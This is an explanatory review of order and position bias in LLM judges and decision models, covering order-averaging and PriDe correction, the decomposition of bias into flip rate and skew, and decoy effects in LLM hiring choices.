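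Three judges compared 40 pairs of each type at temperature 0, with ties allowed. Llama-3.1-8B tied on all 40 pairs of identical real texts, but it preferred one candidate in all 40 empty pairs and all 40 pairs of spaces. Pooling the three types would give a false-preference rate of 67% (80/120), which would misleadingly suggest that the judge often invents differences between ordinary texts, when all 80 false preferences came from blank pairs. Those 80 results amount to little more than two observations, because each type of blank repeated a single prompt at temperature 0.

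The judges then compared 60 pairs of differently worded texts that met the same checklist of requirements. Each pair appeared in both orders.

| Judge | Identical real texts: chose a side | Equal texts: same slot twice | Equal texts: same text twice | Equal texts: tie in one order | Equal texts: tie in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 40 | 58 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0 of 40 | 32 | 27 | 1 | 0 |
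| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 40 | 5 | 0 | 21 | 34 |

All three judges were correct every time on identical texts, so that test doesn't show how much they differ on different texts that are equal on the checklist. On those, Llama-3.1-8B chose by position in 58 of 60 pairs. Qwen2.5-14B did so in about half and otherwise preferred the same text in both orders, perhaps for a quality the checklist didn't cover. Qwen2.5-32B usually called a tie in at least one order.

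Identical texts are probably easy because a judge can see that they match and answer "tie" without weighing their quality. Rewording one of them removes that shortcut. Forbidding ties in a template with identical candidates can expose a slot preference that allowing them would hide. Two of the models that Buchanan and Foster tested on identical portfolios picked one slot almost every time.

Newer judges did better on some equal pairs. Usami and colleagues wrote 96 pairs of short programs that looked different, and tested every permitted input to confirm that both programs in each pair gave the same output. Qwen3.8, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Super returned a tie in both orders for all 96. The prompt limited the comparison to correctness, excluding style, length and efficiency, so "equal" had a precise meaning. However, the programs came from only eight simple templates, and two good job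 applications are rarely equal in such a clear sense.

A judge that always answers "tie" would also pass every test with identical texts. Usami and colleagues therefore paired each duplicate test with a comparison in which one answer was known to be better. On 102 tasks from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for judges, Qwen2.5-32B never chose between duplicates under either of two instructions, but it picked the better answer 82% of the time with neutral wording and only 59% with a stricter wording that led to many more ties.

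With zero false preferences in 102 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 2.9% at one-sided 95% confidence. In a later run on the same tasks, gpt-oss-120b chose between duplicates twice under the neutral wording. It picked A both times, but two cases are too few to show a preference for A.

### Twelve identical options

Two studies from November 2026 gave identical options to Laya, a decision model with 421 million parameters. Laya reads a text, a question and a list of options in one pass and gives each option a probability instead of writing a reply. It therefore can't report a tie, and the evaluator can measure even a slight preference.

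Khan and Logesh L (2026), in *Maya a1*, gave every option the same description and assigned letters to slots at random, so they could measure slot preference separately from letter preference. With 12 options, Laya chose the most-chosen slot 18% of the time and the least-chosen 4%, a ratio of 4.9 to 1, whereas an even split would give each slot 8.3%. The ratio was only 1.3 to 1 with three options and 1.4 to 1 with five, so a test on a short list would have missed most of the effect. Laya also chose some letters more often than others, but with 12 options this preference was weaker than the slot preference.

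Khan and Logesh L then compared this preference with how the model behaved on real questions. They trained two versions of the model on the same extra examples, one with the options shuffled during training and one without. The flip rates cover 951 questions with 3, 5 or 12 options. The last column shows how much accuracy varied with the slot of the correct answer, after adjusting for question difficulty. It comes from a separate test on 270 questions with 12 options, each asked in 24 random orders.

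| Version | Flip rate, real questions | Favourite to least favourite slot, 12 identical options | Accuracy gap between slots, 12 real options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Laya | 25.8% | 4.9 to 1 | 10.1 points |
| Trained without shuffling | 11.4% | 1.4 to 1 | 4.5 points |
| Trained with shuffling | 7.2% | 2.2 to 1 | 1.4 points |

An evaluator who chose between the two trained versions by their scores on identical options would pick the one that flips more on real questions. The version trained with shuffling has the stronger preference when the options are identical, but it flips less often, and its accuracy gap between slots is small enough to be chance. Khan and Logesh L conclude, consistent with their results, that shuffling removes most of the flips on real questions but leaves a hidden preference that appears only when the content is uninformative.

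*Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and Navin Kumar R, 2026) repeated the test on Laya with 120 unrelated texts. With 12 identical options, the favourite slot got 2.17 times an even share, or about 18%, which matches the earlier result. After the model had extra training, the favourite slot got 1.54 times an even share. The researchers had set a limit of twice an even share, but they counted the original model's result as inconclusive because it was close to the limit and came from only 120 texts. With three or five options, the shares were again close to even.

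They also used blanks to check that nothing else in the prompt gave away the answer. When the options had meaningless names and empty descriptions, Laya got 8.5% of 270 questions right, close to the 8.3% expected from guessing. This shows only that the model had no way to find the right answer. It doesn't rule out a slot preference, because a model that always picks the same slot also scores at chance when the correct answers are evenly spread. When the researchers emptied the descriptions but kept the real names, such as "refund" and "password", accuracy was 78.5%, so a template with empty descriptions isn't blank if its labels still carry meaning.

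Both studies concern one small model family and use questions and answer keys written by another model, so the ratios are weak evidence of how strong the preference is in a large chatbot. In *Maya a1*, the language model Gemma 4 31B changed its answer on at most 2.4% of the questions in three sets when the options rotated, whereas the original Laya did so on up to 31.7%. The mismatch between results with identical options and results with real ones is a more general concern, since Usami and colleagues found a similar mismatch in ordinary LLM judges.

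### What each template can establish

The choice of template depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

| Template | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Empty fields | How the system handles missing candidates, and whether the rest of the prompt gives away the answer | How the model treats real candidates |
| Random words or strings | Which slots and labels the model favours when it has to guess | How strong that preference is when the content means something |
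| Identical real texts, ties allowed | Whether the judge invents a difference between duplicates | Whether it falls back on the slot when two texts are different but equally good |
| Identical real texts, no ties | Which slots and labels the model favours for this kind of text | How often order changes a real decision |
| Different texts of equal quality, in both orders | How often the slot decides a close comparison | Whether the texts really are equal, which needs separate evidence, or how often order matters when one is clearly better |

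For the librarian post, the most informative test that needs no answer key would put the same real application in all three slots, forbid ties and shuffle the letters. The evaluator should run it once with a strong application and once with a weak one, using the same instruction as in the real comparison. If the favoured slot changes between the strong and weak applications, as it did for the models that Yin and colleagues tested, no single set of slot shares can correct the real results. If it stays the same, the evaluator still has to run some real applicants in several orders to see whether the preference is strong enough to change who gets the interview.

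## Is it better to average over orders or to correct for the preference?

An evaluator who has run some real comparisons in several orders can use the results in two ways. Aggregation combines the model's answers to the same comparison across orders. Prior correction estimates how much the model favours each letter or slot, then divides that preference out of answers collected in a single order. Aggregation needs more prompts because it runs every comparison several times. The two methods also fix different problems, so the number of prompts isn't the only consideration.

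### How PriDe works

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* introduced PriDe, a prior correction that uses real questions where contextual calibration uses blank ones. It has five steps:

1. Pick a small random share of the questions, such as 5%.
2. Ask each of these in every rotation of its options and record the probability of each letter.
3. For each question, average each letter's log-probability over the rotations, then convert the averages back into probabilities that sum to 1. This is the question's prior.
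4. Average the priors over the sampled questions.
5. Ask every other question once, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and choose the letter with the largest result.

The sampled questions skip step 5, because averaging their rotations already gives an answer.

Step 3 averages by letter, whereas the earlier balancing derivation averaged by candidate, so the candidates' merits cancel and only the letters' priors remain. This needs no answer key, but it relies on the same assumption that a letter helps every candidate equally. Because the letters stay in order, each letter's prior also includes any preference for its slot.

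In the librarian example, the model gave probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 to A, B and C. Suppose earlier shortlists had produced a prior of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. Dividing each probability by its prior gives 1.11, 1.33 and 0.40, which rescale to 0.39, 0.47 and 0.14, so the choice moves from A to B.

If the evaluator samples a share α of questions with K options, PriDe takes 1 + α(K − 1) prompts per question on average. The table compares PriDe with averaging every question over all rotations of its options, for the same 20 older models. "Spread" is the standard deviation of accuracy across option letters.

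| Exam | Method | Prompts per question | Change in spread | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, 4 options | PriDe, 5% sampled | 1.15 | −5.6 | +1.3 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4 options | All rotations | 4 | −8.6 | +5.7 |
| CommonsenseQA, 5 options | PriDe, 5% sampled | 1.2 | −6.9 | +1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA, 5 options | All rotations | 5 | −11.2 | +7.9 |

PriDe achieved more than 60% of rotation's reduction in spread with about a quarter of the computation, but less than a quarter of rotation's gain in accuracy. It can also make a small bias worse. For Llama-2-70B on MMLU, PriDe raised the spread from 4.1 to 5.7, while rotation lowered it to 2.5.

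Correcting for the preference saves runs only when there are many comparisons. For a single shortlist of three applicants, estimating the prior takes all three rotations, which already give the evaluator the averaged answer. Reusing a prior from earlier shortlists would take fewer runs. The researchers found that priors carried over reasonably well between exam subjects, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different. Priors may carry over less well between shortlists of applicants, because the models Yin and colleagues tested favoured different slots for strong and weak résumés.

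Averaging the model's answers over many comparisons without the rotations in step 2 doesn't isolate its preference, because the average also reflects which answers are right. *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (Zhang, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images. On one set of 1,145 questions, the average probability a model gave to an answer correlated at 0.83 or more with how often that answer was correct. Dividing by this average removed real information and reduced the number of correct answers by up to 15. A recruiter who lists applicants from strongest to weakest would have the same problem, because the unrotated average would count the first applicant's merit as a preference for A.

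### Why a bias score has two parts

A common way to score bias is to count how often a model picks each letter and take the standard deviation of those shares. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* proves that, over a balanced set of orders, this number is exactly a product:

spread of letter shares = flip rate × positional skew

The flip rate here is the share of questions for which reordering the candidates changes the model's choice at least once. The positional skew is the standard deviation of the letter shares among only those questions.

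Suppose a model chooses the same applicant in all four rotations of a list of four. That applicant appears once each as A, B, C and D, so the model picks each letter once. Consistent answers therefore can't make one letter's share of the answers larger than another's, even if they are wrong.

Let F be the flip rate, f(r) the share of all answers that fall on letter r, and g(r) the same share among the flipping questions. With K letters,

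f(r) = (1 − F)/K + F·g(r)

Subtracting 1/K from both sides gives

f(r) − 1/K = F·(g(r) − 1/K)

Each letter's distance from an even share is F times its distance among the flipping questions, so the standard deviation is too.

Here are two invented models, each of which answers 100 questions in four rotations.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that flip | 60 | 12 |
| Their answers on A, B, C, D | 72, 60, 60, 48 | 24, 12, 12, 0 |
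| Positional skew | 0.035 | 0.177 |
| Stable questions' answers, per letter | 40 | 88 |
| All answers on A, B, C, D | 112, 100, 100, 88 | 112, 100, 100, 88 |
| Spread of letter shares | 0.021 | 0.021 |

The letter counts are identical, but the models have different problems. Model 1 changes its answer on most questions and favours A only slightly when it does. Model 2 rarely changes its answer, but half of its unstable answers are A and none are D. Similarly, two real models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on a test of physical common sense and Llama-3.2-3B on a logic test, had nearly the same spread from opposite combinations of instability and letter preference.

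Neither factor needs an answer key, so an evaluator can calculate both for job applicants. But the orders have to be balanced. When the researchers used four random orders instead of the rotations, stable answers were no longer distributed evenly across the letters, so the spread typically differed from the product by about a sixth.

### What each remedy changes

The researchers measured both factors on 41 open-weight checkpoints (released versions of a model) and 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options. The checkpoints came from seven families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The researchers ran each question in every rotation and used the first-token probabilities to determine the model's choice.

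More accurate models flipped much less. The rank correlation with accuracy was −0.95 for flip rate and −0.33 for the skew. Some of the correlation for flip rate is arithmetic, because a question that flips is answered wrongly at least once. A model with 90% accuracy on four-option questions can flip on at most 40% of them. But the correlation also held for models whose accuracy was too low for that limit to matter. Flips were concentrated where the two leading options had similar probabilities, which fits Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's conjecture about uncertainty. The skew followed the letter preference that PriDe estimates.

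The researchers then compared PriDe with a method that pairs each order with its reverse, multiplies each candidate's probabilities in the two orders, and picks the candidate with the largest product. Each rotation has its own reverse, so the method still gives one answer per rotation, and those answers can still differ. The results below are for questions with at least three options.

| Remedy | Questions that stop flipping | Questions that start flipping | Accuracy gap between letters | Rank reversals |
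|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7 points | 15.4% |
| PriDe | 3.5% | 2.7% | 9.6 points | 15.4% |
| Order and its reverse | 15.9% | 0.9% | 8.2 points | 10.6% |
| PriDe, then order and its reverse | 16.7% | 1.0% | 5.3 points | 10.6% |

The accuracy gap is how much a model's score changes when every correct answer moves from the model's worst letter to its best. A rank reversal occurs when rotating the options makes two models swap places on a benchmark.

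PriDe typically lowered the skew by about a third, but it introduced nearly as many flips as it removed. Pairing an order with its reverse typically lowered the skew by about a quarter and removed about a third of the flips. Measuring only the spread of accuracy between letters would have hidden this difference, because both remedies reduced it from 6.4 points to 3.6. The difference matters for leaderboards, because PriDe left as many model rankings dependent on order as before.

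If every question had the same letter preference, dividing by the right prior would remove all the flips. It may fail to do so because the preference varies between questions. Suppose A's bonus, on a log scale, is 2.0 on some questions and zero on others, with an average of 1.0. Subtracting 1.0 leaves a bonus of 1.0 for A on the first group and creates a penalty of 1.0 on the second. Answers in both groups can still flip, but in opposite directions, so the letter shares look even. The researchers did not separate this explanation from errors in estimating the prior.

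Reversing a list doesn't cancel a preference for its middle. With four options, A swaps with D and B with C, so the product keeps any advantage that one of these pairs has over the other. A preference for A alone is only half removed, leaving a smaller preference for both A and D. On four-option questions, the remaining preference was on average about half the size of the original. PriDe can remove this remainder, which is why using it with reversal gave the smallest accuracy gap of the four rows.

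About two in five of the newly stable answers were wrong. Pairing orders raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it also raised the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation by 6.2 points. In 90% of the newly stable wrong answers, the model had already chosen that option most often across the orders. An evaluator who reports only a lower flip rate would count these questions as improvements.

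### Four orders on two small models

Khan, Logesh and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, measured the effect of full rotation on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, both small enough to run on a laptop. They also tested versions that store the weights less precisely to save memory. Each model answered 1,200 four-option questions from four benchmarks.

One question asks what would be most useful at home during a power failure. The options are flashlights and extra batteries, hats and sunscreen, raincoats and umbrellas, and insect spray and jackets. At full precision (16 bits per weight), the smaller model chose the flashlights in all four rotations. With 4-bit weights, it showed position lock, answering A in all four rotations and so getting only one right.

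A majority vote over those four answers would be a four-way tie. Averaging the probabilities over the rotations gives the right answer, with 0.38 for the flashlights and 0.24 for the next-best option. Khan and colleagues picked this example using a rule that required the average to succeed, so it shows how averaging can work but not how often it does.

Averaging over all four rotations of a list gives the same result whichever rotation comes first, so the flip rate over those rotations is zero by construction. To measure the remaining sensitivity to order, the researchers also averaged over the four rotations of the reversed list and counted how often the two averages led to different choices.

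| Model | Accuracy, one order | Gain from four orders | Flip rate, one order | Flip rate, four orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, full precision | 49.4% | 5.3 points | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| 1.7B, full precision | 67.4% | 3.8 points | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 0.6B, 4-bit | 35.1% | 12.6 points | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| 1.7B, 4-bit | 61.8% | 4.9 points | 0.34 | 0.19 |

These flip rates are the share of pairs of orders that give different answers, so they are lower than the flip rate in the identity, which counts a question if any order gives a different answer. At full precision, averaging roughly halved the flip rate, but reversing the list still changed the answer to between a seventh and a fifth of the questions. Some of the remaining flips may come from the effects of neighbouring options, which rotation doesn't balance.

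At full precision, most of the gain came from adding a second order, which added 3.5 points for the smaller model and 3.2 for the larger one. With 3-bit weights, both models scored near chance and averaging over four orders barely helped, since averaging can only recover a preference for the content if the model still has one.

How the answers were combined had little effect on accuracy. Averaging log-probabilities left the fewest flips wherever the model still performed above chance, as expected from the balancing derivation. For the 4-bit 0.6B model, the remaining flip rate was 0.27 with log-probabilities, 0.31 with probabilities and 0.33 with a majority vote.

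Extra orders can also be a better use of computing power than extra precision. Two orders with 6-bit weights required reading 22% less weight data than one order at full precision, and scored 4.1 and 3.2 points higher. Four orders with 4-bit weights required reading slightly more weight data than one full-precision run and did no better. The weights were compressed with the simplest kind of rounding, so the break-even point may differ with better methods.

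### When the model returns only text

PriDe works by dividing probabilities, which a text reply such as "A" doesn't provide. For GPT-3.5-turbo, which returned only text, the PriDe researchers sampled 100 answers to each prompt and used each option's share as its probability. With 100 samples per prompt, a four-option question takes about 115 calls on average, compared with four for a majority vote over four rotations.

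In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) tested such a vote on 1,140 MMLU questions, using the models' text replies. They also tried telling the models to reason before answering.

| Model | One order | Vote over four | One order, with reasoning | Vote over four, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 82.1% | 89.1% | 89.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 85.4% | 86.8% | 90.3% |
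| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 75.2% | 75.3% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 61.9% | 65.6% | 70.7% |

Without reasoning, voting gained at most 2.8 points. A single prompt that asked for reasoning did at least as well as four prompts without it, and much better for two of the models. Combining voting with reasoning added another 3 to 5 points for every model except GPT-4.1 mini. If only accuracy matters, reasoning is the first thing to try.

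Reasoning can make a model favour particular letters less without making its answers more stable. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers across the rotations on 54.7% of questions without reasoning and 53.3% with it, a difference small enough to be chance. But the spread of its accuracy between letters fell from 5.6 points to 0.8. That spread is the flip rate (the share of questions on which its answer changed) multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the changes favoured particular letters, so almost all of the improvement came from the changes becoming more even.

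For some newer models, much of the instability has little to do with order. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* compared reordering the options with repeating the prompt exactly on 535 MMLU questions. GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.6% of its answers when the options were reordered and 1.7% when the prompt was repeated. The figures were 6.7% and 6.2% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and 21.0% and 16.8% for GPT-6 Luna. None of the three showed a detectable letter preference, so a prior correction would have nothing to remove. Voting over several runs could still help by averaging out random variation. Rotating the options takes no more model calls than repeating the prompt, so the evaluator may as well rotate them and average over both order effects and random variation.

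### Matching the remedy to the purpose

For a single decision, such as which applicant to interview, averaging is better because it measures the model's response to these applicants, whereas correction relies on a prior estimated from other comparisons. With three applicants, the evaluator can run all six orders. If the model returns only text, the evaluator can count how many orders each applicant wins and treat a near-even split as undecided.

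Low agreement between orders is also a useful sign that an answer may be wrong. In Khan and colleagues' test at full precision, a correct answer had more agreement across orders than an incorrect one about 70% of the time for the smaller model and 80% for the larger, counting ties as half. Agreement distinguished correct from incorrect answers slightly better than the model's confidence in a single order did.

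For a large exam on an open-weight model, PriDe is a reasonable choice when the budget allows little more than one prompt per question and the aim is to stop scores from depending on where the correct answers are. To rank models with similar scores, the evaluator needs aggregation, because PriDe didn't reduce rank reversals. With two prompts per question, the evaluator can apply PriDe first and then pair each order with its reverse. Zhang's results on images also support averaging for stability. In all 28 combinations of model and dataset, averaging over rotations reduced the flips caused by reversing the list. Accuracy rose in 24, stayed the same in two and fell in two.

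In *TINY*, Guda, Francis and colleagues reduce the computation needed to vote over every possible order by storing the model's processing of the question and reusing it for each order. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) also presents this method. It should help most when a long passage comes before short options. It would save much less in hiring, where the job advert is short and the résumés being reordered make up most of the prompt.

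## What can a balanced result conceal or leave uncorrected?

A model that answers B to every prompt appears unbiased once an evaluator averages over both orders, because each candidate is B in half the prompts and so wins half of them. A model with no preference between the candidates gets the same score, and so does one that only leans towards A.

| Model's behaviour | X wins when first (A) | X wins when second (B) | Balanced share for X |
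|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Leans towards A | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Always answers B | 0% | 100% | 50% |

When K candidates rotate through the positions, a model that always returns the same letter picks each candidate exactly 1/K of the time. This behaviour, called position lock, produces the same average as indifference between the candidates. The equal wins for men and women in Rozado's alternated-label experiment were uninformative for the same reason.

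A weaker slot preference pulls scores only part of the way to 50%. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines 27 runs in which models chose between pairs of texts, shown in both orders, to measure how often they picked the one written by a language model. Order decided between 8% and 84% of the items, with a median of 40%. If the model in each run picked the machine-written text in 70% of the remaining items, the balanced score would be 68% for the run least affected by order and 53% for the run most affected, so two models with the same taste would appear to differ by 15 percentage points.

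### Nine models and 18 dilemmas

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, show how this can mislead a study of models' values. They wrote 18 dilemmas in Korean, each with two defensible sides, such as fairness and aggregate benefit. Nine models answered each dilemma 40 times with a single letter, 20 times in each order. If P is the share of answers that chose a given side, the index of commitment is

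extremity = average over the dilemmas of 2 × |P − 0.5|

A model that always picks the same side of each dilemma scores 1, and one that splits its answers evenly on every dilemma scores 0. A low score does not necessarily mean that the model is neutral.

On the fairness dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in 20 of 20 draws under both orders. It therefore chose each side half the time, so P was exactly 0.5 and the dilemma added nothing to its index. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the sides swapped, choosing the same side in 93% of its answers.

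Won and colleagues count a dilemma as locked if the model's most common answer is the same letter in both orders. Reversing the order changed each side's letter along with its position, so the model could be favouring either the letter or the position.

| Model | Extremity | Locked dilemmas, of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 9 |
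| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.79 | 3 |
| Grok-3 | 0.79 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0 |

The correlation between the two measures is −0.986, but most of it follows from how they are calculated. Suppose a model answers A in a share a of the draws in one order and a share b in the other. The dilemma then adds |a − b| to the sum used to calculate the index. If the dilemma is locked, meaning the same letter wins in both orders, a and b are on the same side of one half, so it adds less than 0.5, and it adds zero if the model only ever returns one letter. More locked dilemmas therefore mean a lower index, whatever the models are like. Won and colleagues make the same point and do not treat the correlation as a finding.

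The unlocked dilemmas, where the models responded to the content, are more informative. Opus 4.8 scored 0.62 on its seven and Sonnet 5 scored 0.87 on its nine, so neither model was neutral on them.

### How much locking would chance produce?

An indifferent model will sometimes favour the same letter in both orders by luck. In 20 coin tosses, heads and tails each have a 0.412 probability of winning outright, and otherwise they tie. The chance that the same letter wins in both orders is therefore 2 × 0.412² = 0.339, or about six dilemmas in 18. DeepSeek's 18 and Opus's 11 are clearly above that. Chance would produce at least Sonnet's nine about 12% of the time, so Won and colleagues call Sonnet's lock undetermined.

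The caution about Sonnet is probably excessive, because the 0.339 figure applies to a model that is indifferent on all 18 dilemmas. Sonnet's extremity was 0.87 on the unlocked dilemmas, so it can have been close to indifferent on only one or two of them. Adding the nine locked dilemmas gives ten or eleven without a clear preference, and we would expect only three or four of those to lock by chance. This rough calculation was made after the fact, but it points to a real lock.

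If a judge is called once in each order and picks X with probability p regardless of the order, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports that 55.4% of pairs reversed across judges from four older open-weight families. Random variation alone can't produce that rate, so order must have contributed.

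### The same models through different software

Won and colleagues first ran the test through ordinary client software, which adds its own instructions or limits the model's output. They then retested the three most locked models through the companies' programming interfaces (APIs), first with reasoning off and then with reasoning allowed.

| Model | Access | Share locked | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|
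| Claude Opus 4.8 | Client software | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| | API, reasoning off | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| | API, reasoning allowed | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Client software | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| | API, reasoning off | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| | API, reasoning allowed | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Client software | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| | API, reasoning allowed | 0.22 | 0.63 |

DeepSeek has no middle row because it returns nothing without a reasoning budget. For the two Claude models, the whole rise in extremity came from switching from the client to the API, with reasoning off in both. The client's hidden instructions are a plausible cause. Adding a generic agent-style system prompt to the API calls changed Opus's P by 0.17 on average, but did not reproduce the client's results.

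The models also didn't always reason when allowed to. At the highest effort setting, Opus reasoned on only 127 of 720 prompts and Sonnet on 598, so the fall in lock from 0.39 to 0.22 is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning itself.

The lock rates of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also transferred poorly between settings. In *BayesJudge*, order hardly affected DeepSeek's judgements of news summaries, while Haiku chose the second slot in almost every close case. DeepSeek locked on all 18 of the dilemmas, and Haiku on one. The task, language and software all differed, so an evaluator can't rely on a lock rate from another study of the same model.

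Won and colleagues think that what a model chooses always depends on how someone asks and that no setting has special authority, so they don't call the answers given with reasoning allowed the models' true values. Their own data support this view. Through the API, Opus refused to choose in 74 of 720 draws, for instance on the grounds that answering with one letter would distort its judgement, but it never refused through the client. Translating the dilemmas into English moved P by 0.15 to 0.26 on average, depending on the model. Won and colleagues claim only that an unlocked answer measures a response to the dilemma under stated conditions, and that a locked answer doesn't measure one at all.

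A lock doesn't prove that the model has a hidden preference, either. When the prompt forbids ties, a model with no preference still has to return a letter, and always returning B is one way to do so. A locked model may also have a fragile preference, which only repeated sampling would reveal. Letting the model decline to choose helps to separate these cases. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) added "equal" and "depends" to questions about models' stated preferences, 24 models chose one of those options between 48% and 100% of the time, which forced choices would have hidden. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asks models which of two states of the world they prefer and pools both orders into one count. In any study that does this, a locked pair looks like an even preference from the pooled count alone.

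### Disagreements that survive

A model that always returns the same letter has P at exactly 0.5, so full position lock makes a model look neutral, not firmly committed to one side. If one model favours the first side of a dilemma and another favours the second, both by a clear margin, full position lock can't explain the disagreement.

Won and colleagues counted two models as disagreeing on a dilemma if they took opposite sides and P was at least 0.1 from an even split for both. GPT-5.5 and Grok-3 disagreed on ten of the 18 dilemmas, and there were 136 disagreements across all 36 pairs of models. Raising the margin to 0.16, roughly the sampling error with 40 answers, left 113. The exact amount of disagreement is uncertain with so few dilemmas, but much of it is real.

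A lack of disagreement between models is harder to interpret. For example, DeepSeek was locked on every dilemma, so it never took the opposite side from any other model.

### A pull towards certain ratings

Shuffling spreads a model's preference for a position across the candidates, but it doesn't remove a preference for a feature of the candidates themselves, because the feature moves with them. Ovcharov's wrong legal answers, for example, could be recognised from their wording in any order. Rating scales have a similar problem. When a model rates how toxic a comment is, it is also choosing from a list, and the candidates are the points on the scale.

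Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Choices, Fewer Decisions*, tested this on nine models that, like Laya, return a probability for each option. They measured how much of a scale a model uses by its effective number of labels,

exp(H), with H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of answers on label j. On a five-point scale, even use counts as 5 labels. Putting 60% of the answers on the middle point and 10% on each of the others counts as 3.4. If the correct ratings are evenly spread, the model falls 32% short.

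Over 36 datasets with ordered scales, the effective number of labels the models used differed from that of the correct ratings by an average of 26% to 40%, nearly always because the models used too few. In one task with 14 levels of toxicity, the correct answers were evenly spread, but the hosted model JEV 1.13 put 66% of its answers on a single level. JEV's most common rating was in the lower part of the scale on 21 datasets, the middle on nine and the upper part on six, so a habit of giving low scores doesn't fully explain the problem.

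Shuffling the ratings on six of the scales reduced the gap for every model, but much of it remained.

| Model | Gap, original order | Gap, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| JEV 1.13 | 35% | 30% |
| KEV-4B | 45% | 26% |
| StartLux-0.8B | 52% | 46% |
| StartLux-27B | 43% | 35% |

Slot preference therefore caused some of the pull, but less than half for each of these four models. Shuffling also changed many individual answers. Only 58–78% of items got the same rating under two random orders, although average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

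Gao and colleagues treat the remaining gap as a bias in how models use ordered scales. Difficulty may explain part of it, since a rater who can't tell neighbouring levels apart may fall back on a typical one. Four datasets with unordered categories had gaps of only 1–13%, but they were much easier. In the shuffling test, the models got 83–91% of the unordered items right and 22–29% of the ordered ones. Using 14 levels instead of two for the same texts raised JEV's gap from 4% to 46%, but finer levels are also harder to tell apart. Whatever the cause, someone who has a model score job applicants from 1 to 10 can't assume that shuffling the scores will make it use all ten.

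### An extra applicant who shouldn't matter

The calculation that justified balancing also assumed that the odds between two candidates don't depend on which other candidates are in the list. Choice theorists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Reordering the list can't test this assumption, because every order contains the same candidates.

Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, tested for this bias by adding an applicant whom nobody should hire. Their example below is for a nursing post where two skills count equally.

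| Applicant | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 years | 6 years |
| Competitor | 6 years | 3 years |
| Decoy | 2 years | 5 years |

The decoy is worse than the target on both skills but better than the competitor on patient care. Adding the decoy made GPT-3.5 choose the target more often in all six occupations tested, and GPT-4 in five of the six. Researchers have long known this pattern in people as the attraction effect. Valkanova and Yordanov averaged GPT-4's choices over all six orders of the three applicants, with 100 answers per order, and the effect remained. A stronger tendency to choose by slot wouldn't explain it either, because a model that always picks the same slot would, across all orders, choose the target half the time with two applicants and only a third of the time with three.

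Explaining the effect in the prompt and warning against it did not reliably reduce it. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an applicant could exploit the effect by submitting a second, weaker CV.

Both models are now old, and each applicant had only two qualifications. Newer tests confirm that extra options affect the choice between the others, though not always in the same direction. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, made 299,463 calls to JEV 1.13 on tasks such as sorting bank customers' queries. With positions balanced throughout, they measured how adding a third option changed the odds between the right answer and its strongest rival. Every kind of added option shifted the odds, even an unrelated news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability. Typical shifts on the two main datasets were 0.20 to 0.52 in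 log-odds, enough to turn a 50/50 choice into one between 55/45 and 63/37. On the banking queries, most kinds of added option changed the top choice for 5–6% of items, and a paraphrase of the wrong answer changed it for 15%.

An option similar to the wrong answer took probability from that answer and so helped the right one. This is the opposite of the attraction effect, in which a similar option makes the one it resembles more likely to be chosen. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found a weaker version of the first effect in four LLM judges that chose among three chatbot answers, two of them from models A and B. When the third answer came from a close relative of A instead of an unrelated model, the log-odds of choosing A's answer over B's fell by 0.10 with all questions pooled. Within individual questions, the average shift was only 0.03 and could have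 been zero.

These results don't overturn the hiring study, because neither experiment added an option that was plainly worse than one of the others. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) did test such an option, and its simulated travellers rarely took the inferior route but shifted towards the route that beat it. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) also cites a 2025 study by Bösch that found the decoy effect in agents operating graphical interfaces.

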